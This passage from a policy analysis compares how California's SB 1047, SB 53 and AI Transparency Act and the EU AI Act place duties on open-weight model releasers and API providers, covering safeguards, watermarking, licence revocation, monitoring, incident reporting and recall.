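The final text also contains what looks like a drafting slip. A fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million and stayed under the compute threshold. Taken literally, this means a copy retrained for $500 to remove its refusals would not have been a derivative. But the supporters' summary treats any modified version as a derivative, and under other clauses developers had to assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A court might well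 have followed the evident purpose, but the releaser could not have been sure of that before a lawsuit.

### What a releaser still had to do before release

Before making a covered model available, a developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place so that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would do so. Both rules covered derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them, while the duties on shutdown, cybersecurity and incident reports covered only derivatives "controlled by the developer".

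Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and each model could give a terrorist serious help with a biological weapon. One company offers its model through an API. It can train the model to refuse, filter requests and close suspicious accounts, and a court might find that this was reasonable care. The other company wants to publish the weights. It can also train its model to refuse, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo that training cheaply, and the company has no accounts to close. To satisfy the same rule, it would probably have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model or not publish the weights, even though the first company could sell an equally capable model.

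This disparity is easier to defend than the one in the April definition. The developer had to act while it still had full control of the weights, so it could comply by testing, removing dangerous training data, or offering the model through an API. The rule also forbade publication only where the danger was serious. For a model that gave no material help towards mass casualties, the releaser mainly had to do testing and paperwork, as an API provider did. Whether the rule was fair for dangerous models depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already pose.

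Several limits kept the duty from becoming a guarantee. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Calvin said the original developer would not be responsible if a malicious person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Other covered models did not count as "elsewhere", so a releaser could not claim this exception because a rival's model gave the same answers.

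The Attorney General could seek penalties for a violation of the safety duties only if it caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the training compute, which is about $10 million for the smallest covered model. For later violations it was 30%. The Attorney General could seek damages in addition to these penalties.

### The dispute over open models

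The bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the dispute over it grew afterward. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he was surprised by how toxic the division was.

Many critics feared that the companies publishing the best models would stop releasing them. In an August letter to Wiener, House Science Committee Democrats pointed out that smaller companies had access to advanced models because bigger companies had made them available. They argued that if the original developer had to answer for misuse by others, it would naturally stop publishing. Startups told reporters much the same, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, and named Meta as the company they feared would stop.

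A related objection was that the bill regulated models rather than whole systems in use. People who work with open models typically have just the model, while a company like OpenAI surrounds its model with filters and other software. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, a July article, argued for regulating systems on the grounds that rules about models fall hardest on the open community, even though most of the harm so far had probably come through closed systems. This describes the burden fairly, but it is less persuasive as an argument about safety, because the lack of filters is part of why a dangerous open model would be harder to contain.

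Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), an August letter to Wiener, raised both kinds of unevenness. The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, some of them open-source, and wrote that startups could not match the "armies of lawyers" at large companies. It argued that the $100 million threshold was nearly meaningless because many AI startups had raised more than that. It also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way.

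The bill's text does not support that last claim. A modified copy might be a derivative, but the duties fell on developers, and the bill defined a developer as someone who had carried out a very large training or fine-tuning run. Andreessen Horowitz counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, and its examples came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, not from startups. The firm was right, however, that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost at the time. The $10 million test added one within weeks.

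The firm also argued that the bill was unconstitutional under *Pike* because its burden on interstate commerce far exceeded any benefit to California. No court had to decide the question because the governor vetoed the bill.

Wiener replied that the largest labs had already promised to do the safety testing the bill required, and that developers of any size could already be sued if their models contributed to harm. Under SB 1047, only the Attorney General could sue. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims for purely economic losses. That answer is weak for the harms in the bill, because the victims of a biological attack would not have signed a contract with the developer, and their losses would not be purely economic.

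Neither side could show what Meta or anyone else would have done. Wiener pointed out that the bill covered no model yet released, so the dispute was about the release of future, larger models. It was reasonable to fear that the bill would discourage those releases, because anyone releasing such a model would have had to predict what a court would consider reasonable care when safeguards are so easy to remove. The claim that the bill would end open-weight releases in general had little support in the final text.

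### Computing clusters

The bill also imposed duties on companies that own computing clusters, which it defined as networked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. In June, the shutdown duty had covered only training. Fines ran up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

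The words "or operate" could have covered some copies that a releaser could not shut down. If a stranger had been running a modified model on a huge rented cluster, the cloud company would have had the means to stop it. But the duty would have applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a downloaded model takes far less, so the duty would not have covered a copy on one rented server or in somebody's office.

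### The veto and SB 53

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". Newsom also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions. The message mentioned neither open models nor the shutdown duty. Newsom did agree with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

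Acting on these objections would make the law uneven in different ways. Dropping the $100 million threshold to cover small dangerous models would bring in small labs, which SB 1047 did not cover. A law based on where people use a model would suit API providers, who can see at least some of that use, better than open-weight releasers, who see hardly any. Such a law could avoid this problem by putting the duty on the businesses that deploy the model.

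Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower transparency bill. *CalCompute* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an amendment under which large developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. They would not have to keep that ability, a difference from SB 1047 that the committee pointed out. An API provider could have answered "yes" and an open-weight releaser "only on our own servers", with almost no burden on either. The law in force since January 2026 appears to have dropped this disclosure requirement. It requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but has no separate item on shutdown.

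## Labels on generated media and revocable licences: California's AI Transparency Act

SB 1047 never took effect, but California did enact the AI Transparency Act, which deals with copies of a model in other people's hands. The act requires hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and sound so that people can check where a file came from. It also requires developers to act when a licensee of their system removes the marking.

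Senator Josh Becker's SB 942 created the Act in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, postponed its start from January to August 2, 2026 and added duties, starting later, for large online platforms, model hosts and makers of cameras and recorders. Becker's second bill, SB 1000, replaced many of the original rules eight weeks after they took effect. SB 1000 became law on September 30, 2026 and took effect immediately, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

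### The hidden mark and the tool that reads it

The Act applies to a "covered provider", anyone who creates, codes or otherwise produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. Under the enacted text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, a provider must put a latent disclosure in any image, video or audio that its system creates or alters, to the extent technically feasible. The rule does not cover text or minor edits such as cropping or changing the brightness.

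A latent disclosure is a mark that software can read. It must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also follow widely recognised industry standards and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with".

The provider must also offer a free verification tool. A user uploads a file or pastes a link, and the tool reports whether the provider's system made or changed it. Other software must be able to use the tool through an API. SB 1000 lets a provider send people to somebody else's tool, as long as that tool can read the provider's marks.

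One of the two main ways developers can mark a file is to attach metadata, a record that travels with the file, and sign it cryptographically so that tampering shows. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people document events on video, described this method's main weakness in a letter to Becker. Content Credentials, the dominant system, ties the record to the file's exact bytes, so cropping a picture breaks the tie. The editing program can issue a new record that links to the old one, but often it doesn't.

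The other way is to put a watermark in the pixels or the sound. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warns that screenshots, compression and ordinary editing software can strip watermarks fairly easily. People can also fake them by passing a real photograph through a generator that returns it unchanged except for the mark. The "extraordinarily difficult to remove" standard is therefore demanding even for the best-equipped company.

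### The same mark on an API and in a download

An API provider generates and watermarks each picture on its own computers, then sends the customer the finished picture. Anyone who wants to remove the watermark has to alter that picture. If people find a way to do that, the provider can switch to a stronger watermark for all its customers.

Anyone who downloads a model also gets the software that marks its output. If marking is a separate step after generation, the user can delete that step and produce unmarked pictures. A developer can instead build the watermark into the generation process, but people who have the weights can retrain the model to remove the watermark. Signing metadata requires a secret key, and if a releaser put its key in a public download, anyone could sign any picture in the releaser's name.

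A releaser may or may not have broken the law when somebody switches off the marking, depending on how one reads the standard. The Act requires a mark in the content. A releaser could argue that it complies if its model, as published, makes pictures with a mark that is hard to remove, because pictures from an altered copy never had a mark to remove. The Act's separate rules for licensees who modify a system support this argument, since those rules would have little purpose if the original provider were already in breach.

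Under a stricter reading, a mark that the user can switch off in a minute is not extraordinarily difficult to remove. The releaser would then have to rely on the phrase "to the extent it is technically feasible". An opponent could reply that a lasting mark was feasible for the same model on an API, and that the releaser made it infeasible by publishing the weights. The first reading fits the text better, but penalties are $5,000 a day, and a releaser without lawyers may not want to risk relying on it.

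### The duty to revoke a licence

The original Act's licensing rules were a second problem for open-weight releasers. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required a provider that licensed its system to bind the licensee by contract to keep the marking working. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled the marking, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

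An API provider could do this by closing an account, and a company that licensed its model to a few businesses could put a clause in each contract. But people who publish weights often use standard open-source licences, and some of these are expressly irrevocable. For instance, Apache 2.0 grants a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence to anyone who keeps to its terms, and those terms do not require anyone to keep a watermark. A releaser that had used Apache 2.0 could not obey the Act without breaking its own licence. Even if it had revoked the licence, anyone who had downloaded the weights would still have had them.

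SB 1000 went through several versions of this duty while also widening the group of developers it applied to:

| Version | Which public systems | What the provider must do about a licensee who disables the marking |
|---|---|---|
| SB 942 (2024) | Those with over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Revoke the licence within 96 hours |
| SB 1000 as introduced, February 2026 | All | Revoke the licence within 48 hours |
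| June 9, 2026 | All | Terminate an identifiable licensee's authorisation within 72 hours |
| August 21, 2026, and as enacted | All | Terminate it or send a notice within 72 hours |

In June GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting company, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. They argued that developers can build on one another's work because open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and that a duty to revoke them would create uncertainty for everyone downstream. They also thought the duty unnecessary, since the Act already covered developers who modify a system and deploy it. They proposed the European Union's approach instead, which they described as using documentation to tell users about good practice.

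The claim that the Act already covered people who modify a system was only partly right. Once SB 1000 removed the user threshold, anyone who published an altered model would normally be a covered provider. But someone who removed the marking and kept the model on a home computer would not be covered, because nobody else could use the system. That person could still post unmarked pictures online, subject only to the rules for licensees.

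The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free-software licensing, took the opposite side. In its response, *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) pointed out that the generative systems in wide use are not open source and that GitHub had not named any release the law would prevent. The Conservancy's template letter, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, similarly argues that none of the coalition's members releases a complete generative system under an open-source licence. That is a fair criticism of the coalition, but the duty applied to any licensed system, and some developers, such as the Apertus team, do publish weights under Apache 2.0.

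Kühn also argued that companies could comply while still using permissive licences such as MIT, because these let a distributor add a term that satisfies California. This would work for a new release, though people who downloaded it would not get the irrevocable permission that the coalition wanted to protect. It would not help with models already published without the added term.

The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires people who pass on a program to pass on the same freedoms. Anyone who can't satisfy both the GPL and another legal obligation may not distribute the program. Kühn concluded that everyone in the chain, from the company down, would then have to stop distributing it, which would resolve the legal conflict by ending the open release. Kühn also pointed out that the GPL ends automatically for anyone who breaks its terms. However, removing a watermark doesn't in itself break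 the GPL, which exists to let people modify software.

A developer could have written a licence that complied with the June draft, but many existing licences did not comply. A releaser that had already used one of those licences could not obey the duty.

WITNESS found the Conservancy's argument persuasive and defended termination for a different reason. It argued that a developer's own compliance protects nobody once a licensee removes the marking, and that termination was then the only way to stop the licensee. It also argued that if licensees faced no consequences, only some AI content would carry marks, and viewers would learn that marks were unreliable. This is a strong argument for giving licensees their own duty, but a weaker one for enforcing that duty through the licence, because someone who ignores the law on marking could also ignore a termination.

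Companies with closed models also complained. TechNet, a technology industry group, supported the bill if amended but objected that it made model developers responsible for policing downstream compliance.

On August 21, four days after WITNESS wrote, the Assembly amended the bill to let providers send a notice instead of ending the licence. According to an Assembly analysis, the new "notice-and-cure" procedure took account of common digital licensing practices. The Assembly passed the bill 72 to 0.

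### What the enacted clause requires

Commentary from the summer describes a duty to terminate that is no longer in the law. Section 22757.3(b), as enacted, works like this:

1. When a provider licenses its system, it must notify the licensee of the licensee's obligations under the Act.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours from discovering this to act. It can terminate the licensee's authorisation. Or it can notify the licensee of the breach and of the provider's duty to report continued noncompliance to the Attorney General.
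3. A licensee that receives the notice has 96 hours to report back. It must either restore compliance or stop using the system and making it available, including any copy or modified version, and tell the provider which it did.
4. If the provider gets no report, or the licensee reports that it did neither, the provider must report the licensee to the Attorney General.
5. The provider does not have to monitor or investigate what licensees do.

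A releaser can now choose the notice and leave its licence unchanged. The licensee has to stop because state law requires it, even though the copyright holder's permission still stands.

This leaves a releaser with a modest amount of work. It needs to include a file of legal information with the weights, monitor an inbox, and occasionally send a letter. An API provider has to do much the same when it licenses its system to another company, though it can also switch off access. The words "knows" and "identifiable" mean the releaser does not have to track down anonymous users, and similar limits are useful in other laws too.

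The old duty did poorly on the three steps from employment law. Some releasers could not meet it, it did little to stop unmarked pictures, and a notice would do about as much to stop them. The notice may even be more effective, since a licensee that ignores it faces its own penalty.

The drafting still has gaps. The duty to stop and report applies to a licensee that "receives a notice", so a provider that terminates the authorisation without giving that notice may have to rely on copyright or contract law to make the licensee stop. SB 1000 also deleted the clause that let public lawyers seek an injunction against a licensee. The general penalty of $5,000 per violation remains, but the rule that counts each day as a new violation does not mention licensees.

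### One image model, three situations

Suppose a company trains an image model and first offers it through an API. Its servers generate each picture, sign the metadata and add a watermark. Cropping the picture may break the metadata, but the watermark may survive. Customers cannot edit the marking code, and if one finds a way around it, the company can close the account well within 72 hours.

The company then publishes the weights under Apache 2.0. The release includes code that adds the watermark by default, a notice about the Act, and a link to the company's verification tool. The company can't include its signing key, so it must provide trustworthy metadata another way or argue that signing is not technically feasible. After release, it does not know what most users do with the model, and the Act doesn't require it to find out.

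A hobbyist retrains the model to generate watercolours, deletes the watermark code because it slows the program down, and uploads the result to a public model site under a username. On Monday at 9 a.m. somebody reports this to the company by email. Once the company has confirmed that the marking is gone, it has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to act. The June draft would have required it to terminate the hobbyist's authorisation, but Apache 2.0 doesn't allow termination for this reason. Under the enacted clause, the company can send the hobbyist a message through the model site instead.

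If the hobbyist receives the message at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, they have until 9 a.m. on Saturday to restore the watermark, or to take the model down and stop using it. If no report arrives, the company informs the Attorney General, but the clause sets no deadline for doing so. This clause doesn't stop people who have already downloaded the watercolour version from using it, because it applies to licensees who *modified* a system, and they changed nothing.

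More seriously, the hobbyist has probably become a covered provider by publishing a generative system that Californians can use. A covered provider has the same duties as the company and faces a possible penalty for each day of violation. Leaving the unmarked model up for 30 days could lead to $150,000 in penalties.

### The deleted threshold

Before SB 1000, the hobbyist would have been exempt, because the watercolour model would not have had a million monthly users. That threshold was flawed for open weights, since releasers can't count the people who run downloaded copies, but it kept individuals and most small labs out of the Act. SB 1000 made the licensing duty workable for open-weight releasers, but it also gave thousands of small releasers new duties.

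In the Senate's analysis of the bill, Becker justified the change on the grounds that marking costs little compared with developing a model. This is convincing for a company that trains models from scratch, but less so for someone who adapts a published model over a weekend, because learning the marking standards could take longer than the retraining. Including small developers makes sense because a fake picture from an obscure model can deceive as many people as one from a famous model. But the Act might have provided the same protection with less work for people who adapt models if it had only forbidden them to remove marking supplied by the original developer.

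SB 1000 makes one of the new duties easier to meet by letting small providers use a third-party verification tool. A hobbyist could point users to the original company's tool instead of running a public service for years. But the tool must be "clearly and conspicuously accessible through the user interface" of the system, and a file of weights has no user interface. A link on the download page would be sensible, but nothing in the Act establishes that it would be enough.

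The original Act required the mark to carry the listed information only where this was "technically feasible and reasonable". SB 1000 also removed "and reasonable", which works against small providers because those words were their most obvious basis for arguing that a requirement was possible but too expensive to meet. The bill gave newly covered developers no time to prepare, apart from a delay until 2029 for systems that mainly serve as assistive technology for disabled people.

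### Model hosts from January 1, 2027

Under AB 853, from January 1, 2027, a hosting platform also may not "knowingly make available" a generative system that does not place the disclosures the Act requires. A hosting platform is any website or application that offers a system's source code or weights for download by Californians, whether or not it charges. This definition covers Hugging Face and GitHub, and because it has no minimum size, it would also cover a university's download page.

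SB 1000 did not amend this section but greatly extended its reach. A host now has to consider every image, video and audio model it offers, rather than just the handful of well-known models it had to consider when the marking rules applied only to systems with over a million users.

A host can't easily tell which models comply. Where separate software adds the mark, inspecting the weights alone won't reveal whether a system marks its pictures. The host would have to run each model with its accompanying code and then check whether the mark was hard to remove.

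Much therefore depends on "knowingly". The natural reading is that a host breaks the rule only if it knows that the system lacks the required marking, not merely that the system is on the site. A host could then wait for complaints and remove models that turned out to be unmarked. In the watercolour example, the company could send the host a copy of its notice, after which the host would find it hard to claim ignorance. Removing models this way would stop casual downloads without requiring anyone to inspect millions of files.

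A cautious host might go further and demand proof of compliance before every upload, or block Californian users. Either choice would burden small releasers most, because they have the least help with paperwork. Hosts have some reason not to overreact, since the penalty is $5,000 per violation and the rule that counts each day as a separate violation does not list hosting platforms. A court might still count each unmarked model separately.

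### Article 50 in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule in Article 50(2), separate from its duties on developers of general-purpose models. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must give the output a machine-readable mark and make it detectable as artificial. The rule has no user threshold, and the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says that even someone who offers a system for free can be a provider. But the marking has to be effective, robust and reliable only as far as technically feasible, taking account of costs and the state of the art. A small provider can therefore cite costs directly to justify less effective marking, an argument that SB 1000 makes harder in California.

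The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code from June, sets out the details. For images, audio and video, signatories generally need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must also provide a detection tool, normally free. If the tool is expensive to run, signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. The EU has therefore kept a version of the user threshold that California deleted.

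According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), companies that follow the code are presumed to comply, and those that choose another method must show that it is equivalent. Under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. New systems have had to comply since August 2, 2026. Older ones had until December 2, and signatories have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detection work with other systems.

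The code makes two allowances that matter for open weights. Signatories must usually prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, but for systems and models under open-source licences, they need only say in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is good practice. The code does not require anyone to cancel a licence, write to a licensee or report a licensee to the authorities. The second allowance is that signatories need not keep the signing key secret where that is impossible, such as when the system runs on a user's own computer.

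GitHub's coalition was right that this approach avoids the licensing conflict, but the approach doesn't settle what a watermark in downloadable weights has to withstand. The open-source allowance covers only the ban on removing metadata. Open-weight providers still need a watermark that resists deliberate attempts to remove it. An EU releaser whose users can delete the watermarking step faces much the same uncertainty as one in California.

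The code also encourages developers to build watermarking into their models, so that people who build on them don't have to add their own. A determined user could still retrain a model to remove the watermark, but a hobbyist who only wants it to produce watercolours would probably leave the watermark in. The developer would have to do the engineering only once.

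## Monitoring after release: the EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 50 applies to systems that people use. The AI Act also puts duties on the companies that train the models inside those systems, and some last as long as a model stays on the market. These duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* quotes the Act's definition, which applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers models released for download as well as those offered through an API.

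According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The provider can be based anywhere and have any income. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces providers' duties through its AI Office.

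### Article 53 and the open-source exemption

Every provider has four duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's architecture, training data and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give separate documentation to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

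Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from both sets of documentation, and they don't need a representative either. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Closed competitors have to publish the same kind of summary, which reduces the disadvantage Bommasani and colleagues saw for developers who disclose their data and get sued over it.

To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use it, change it and pass it on. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It may not make money from access to the model. PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines treat charging for commercial use as monetisation, even if the licence is free for other users. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts, unless the developer does it strictly for security and without commercial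 gain. The Apertus team records each user's agreement to a policy before the download, so any personal data in those records would have to fall within that exception. Llama's restrictive licence probably wouldn't qualify.

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that both a strict and a loose reading of "open-source" would cause problems. If the term required developers to publish their training data, most open-weight models would lose the exemption and, in De Gregorio's view, face the full duties for systemic risk. If publishing the weights were enough, dangerous models might escape scrutiny. Both concerns seem overstated. A developer whose model loses the exemption only has to provide the documentation and appoint a representative, because the systemic-risk duties depend on what the model can do. A model with systemic risk doesn't qualify for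 the exemption under either reading.

None of the Article 53 duties requires control over copies of a model, so open-weight releasers could have met them all. The exemption saves them paperwork, which helps small labs most.

### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". This is the risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, from capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

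Open-source models in this class lose the exemption. The European Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models support research and that publishing them provides transparency. But the extra duties exist because of what a stranger could do with a very capable model, and transparency doesn't change that.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It can argue at the same time that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which may help open-weight labs whose models are large but not among the best. The duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument.

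The EU's heaviest duties have no revenue threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as the two figures in SB 1047's threshold imply, then 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, cost $10 million. At that price, a lab with 30 staff and a $20 million training run could come under those duties, although SB 1047 would not have covered it. Many open models fall below the EU threshold, however. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to models small enough to run on consumer hardware, which may escape most of the duties even though anyone can modify them.

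Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts prepared and the Commission published in July 2025. Following the code is a recognised way to show compliance, but it isn't conclusive proof. Providers that don't follow it must show that their own methods are adequate.

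In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, much of the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns the time before release. Signatories define measurable levels of risk in advance and go ahead only if the model's risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories choose the acceptable level themselves but can't adjust it when a launch is near. Their safeguards must also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to distribute the model. This is harder for an open-weight releaser, as it would have been under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

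Signatories must protect a model against theft only until they publish its weights. A closed model is also exempt from the security duties if anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### Watching how people use the model

After release, signatories must gather information that could show the risk has become unacceptable. The code calls this post-market monitoring and lists eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account, though no single method is compulsory. But a company that runs its own products on its model must monitor the model in those products.

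An API provider can meet this requirement with systems it probably already has for catching abuse. It can log requests and answers in a way that protects privacy, which is one of the eleven methods. It can also read hidden chains of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. The code suggests reading them only for models with unpublished weights.

An open-weight releaser can't log how its model is used on other people's computers, but the other nine methods don't require such logs. It can collect feedback, take anonymous reports, pay people who find flaws, and support public leaderboards and academic research. It can search code repositories, known malware and online forums for signs of its model. If it also sells access through an API, it has to monitor that service as well.

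De Gregorio, writing about an earlier draft of the code, objected that monitoring does nothing about the risks of a model once its weights have been released. That is true of most individual misuse. Leaderboards and feedback forms won't detect somebody who writes phishing emails at home with a downloaded model. But monitoring also helps the developer find out what the model can do, whoever is using it. If a researcher discovers a new way to get help with a weapon from one copy, the developer learns something about every copy, and can warn users and change its next release. Published weights may speed up such discoveries, because more people can study the model closely.

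A small lab can set up a reporting address for almost nothing, but somebody has to read the reports and check the forums. The code lets small firms ask the AI Office for help with monitoring, which the office may provide.

The code leaves it unclear when an open-weight releaser may stop monitoring a model. Monitoring lasts until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". An API provider retires a model by switching it off, but after an open-weight releaser deletes its download page, other hosts may still offer the file. If deleting the page counts as retirement, the duty ends while people are still downloading the model, but if it doesn't, the releaser may have to monitor the model indefinitely.

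### Access for outside evaluators

Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model after release. Their access must cover the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one never trained to refuse requests. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators for responsible testing, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

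An API provider can do this by opening free accounts, but it has to build special access to the version with few safeguards and keep that version away from ordinary customers. The code also accepts access on the provider's premises or on hardware the provider supplies.

For an open-weight releaser, making the weights available for download is an accepted way to give evaluators access. Evaluators can then run whatever tests they like without applying to anyone. But the releaser may have kept back a version with fewer safeguards. Publishing that version could be dangerous, so the releaser would need to arrange private access to it. A download is also of little use to an academic group that can't afford the computers to run a very large model.

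The 30-day limit also affects the two kinds of release differently. If an evaluator finds a way around the safeguards of a model on an API, the provider can fix the flaw for all users before the evaluator publishes. An open-weight releaser can offer a corrected version, but old copies remain vulnerable to the published method. The code allows a longer delay if disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk, but for weights that are already public, the danger may be just as great when the delay ends.

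A small lab that sells only API access would have to pay for the evaluators' computing and build the special access with few engineers. If it published its weights, it could meet most of the requirement with hardly any expense or engineering work.

### Reporting serious incidents

The code sets deadlines for a provider's first report of a serious incident to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

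| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the provider's response. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must analyse the causes, with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm.

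Suppose a criminal uses an AI model on March 1 to break into a company's network. If the criminal used an API, the provider might find the session in its logs on March 3 and have to report the attack by March 8. It could identify the account and reconstruct what the model did. If the criminal used a downloaded copy, the developer might not hear of the attack until April 10, when investigators publish their findings. It would have to report by April 15, and might never see the prompts.

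An open-weight releaser can do everything the code requires on incident reporting without tracing copies of its model. Providers report incidents to the best of their knowledge and record what they don't yet know. They must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and companies that modify the model how to report an incident.

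The same wording may therefore create more work for the API provider, which has to report what it sees, than for the open-weight releaser, which sees less and so has less to report. This is fair to the releaser, since a duty to report what it can't know would be pointless, but it leaves the AI Office knowing least about the models that are hardest to correct.

Open-weight releasers could still have to file repeated incident updates with nothing new to report. The code treats an incident as resolved once the provider has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A releaser could argue that publishing a safer version is enough. If the AI Office replied that the old copies still posed a risk, the releaser might have to submit an update every four weeks, or 13 a year.

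The reporting commitment itself makes no exception for small labs. A lab with 30 staff has the same two days as Google to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, including over a weekend. The deadline is manageable because the first report can have gaps. Analysing the causes takes more work, although the code allows less detail for less severe incidents.

### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

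If the risk stops being acceptable, signatories must act, which may mean restricting the model (for example, by changing its licence), withdrawing it or recalling it. An API provider can do any of these on its own servers, but a releaser that used an irrevocable licence can change the terms only for a new release. Open-weight developers had the same difficulty with California's duty to revoke.

The Commission also has enforcement powers that took effect on August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists them: the AI Office can demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), require corrective measures, which can include taking the model off the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and refusing an information request can be enough to incur one,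 according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall is meant to reach products that people already have. Either would end EU customers' access to an API almost at once. For published weights, a withdrawal would close the releaser's download page in the EU, and hosts might then remove their copies. A recall order that covered downloaded copies would repeat the fault of the earliest SB 1047 draft, and a releaser that failed to comply could face a fine. The Commission would do better to order steps the releaser can take, such as warning users and asking hosts to take the model down.

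Because a recall can do little after an open release, it matters how much the AI Office knows beforehand. The office learns early that a model exists, because the provider must notify it when the model will cross the compute threshold. Signatories must approve their general safety framework at least two weeks before release and give it to the office within five business days. But the report explaining why the particular model's risk is acceptable is due only by the time of release. The office can let a signatory acting in good faith deliver the full report 15 business days late, provided the signatory sends an interim version with that explanation without delay.

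For a model on an API, a late report does limited harm, since the Commission can still have the model switched off. But at the rate people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model would be downloaded about 2 million times in 15 business days, or three weeks. A rule that treats both kinds of release alike is therefore too lenient towards open release here. The code suggests offering a model through an API before publishing its weights, but only as one example of a safeguard.

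### When a modifier becomes the provider

Most people who modify a published model don't become its provider, because the Commission's guidelines normally require the modification to use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that this test applies only to modifiers other than the original developer. A model that its original developer trains further remains the same model, regardless of how much training is added.

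Take a published model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. A third of that is 10^25.

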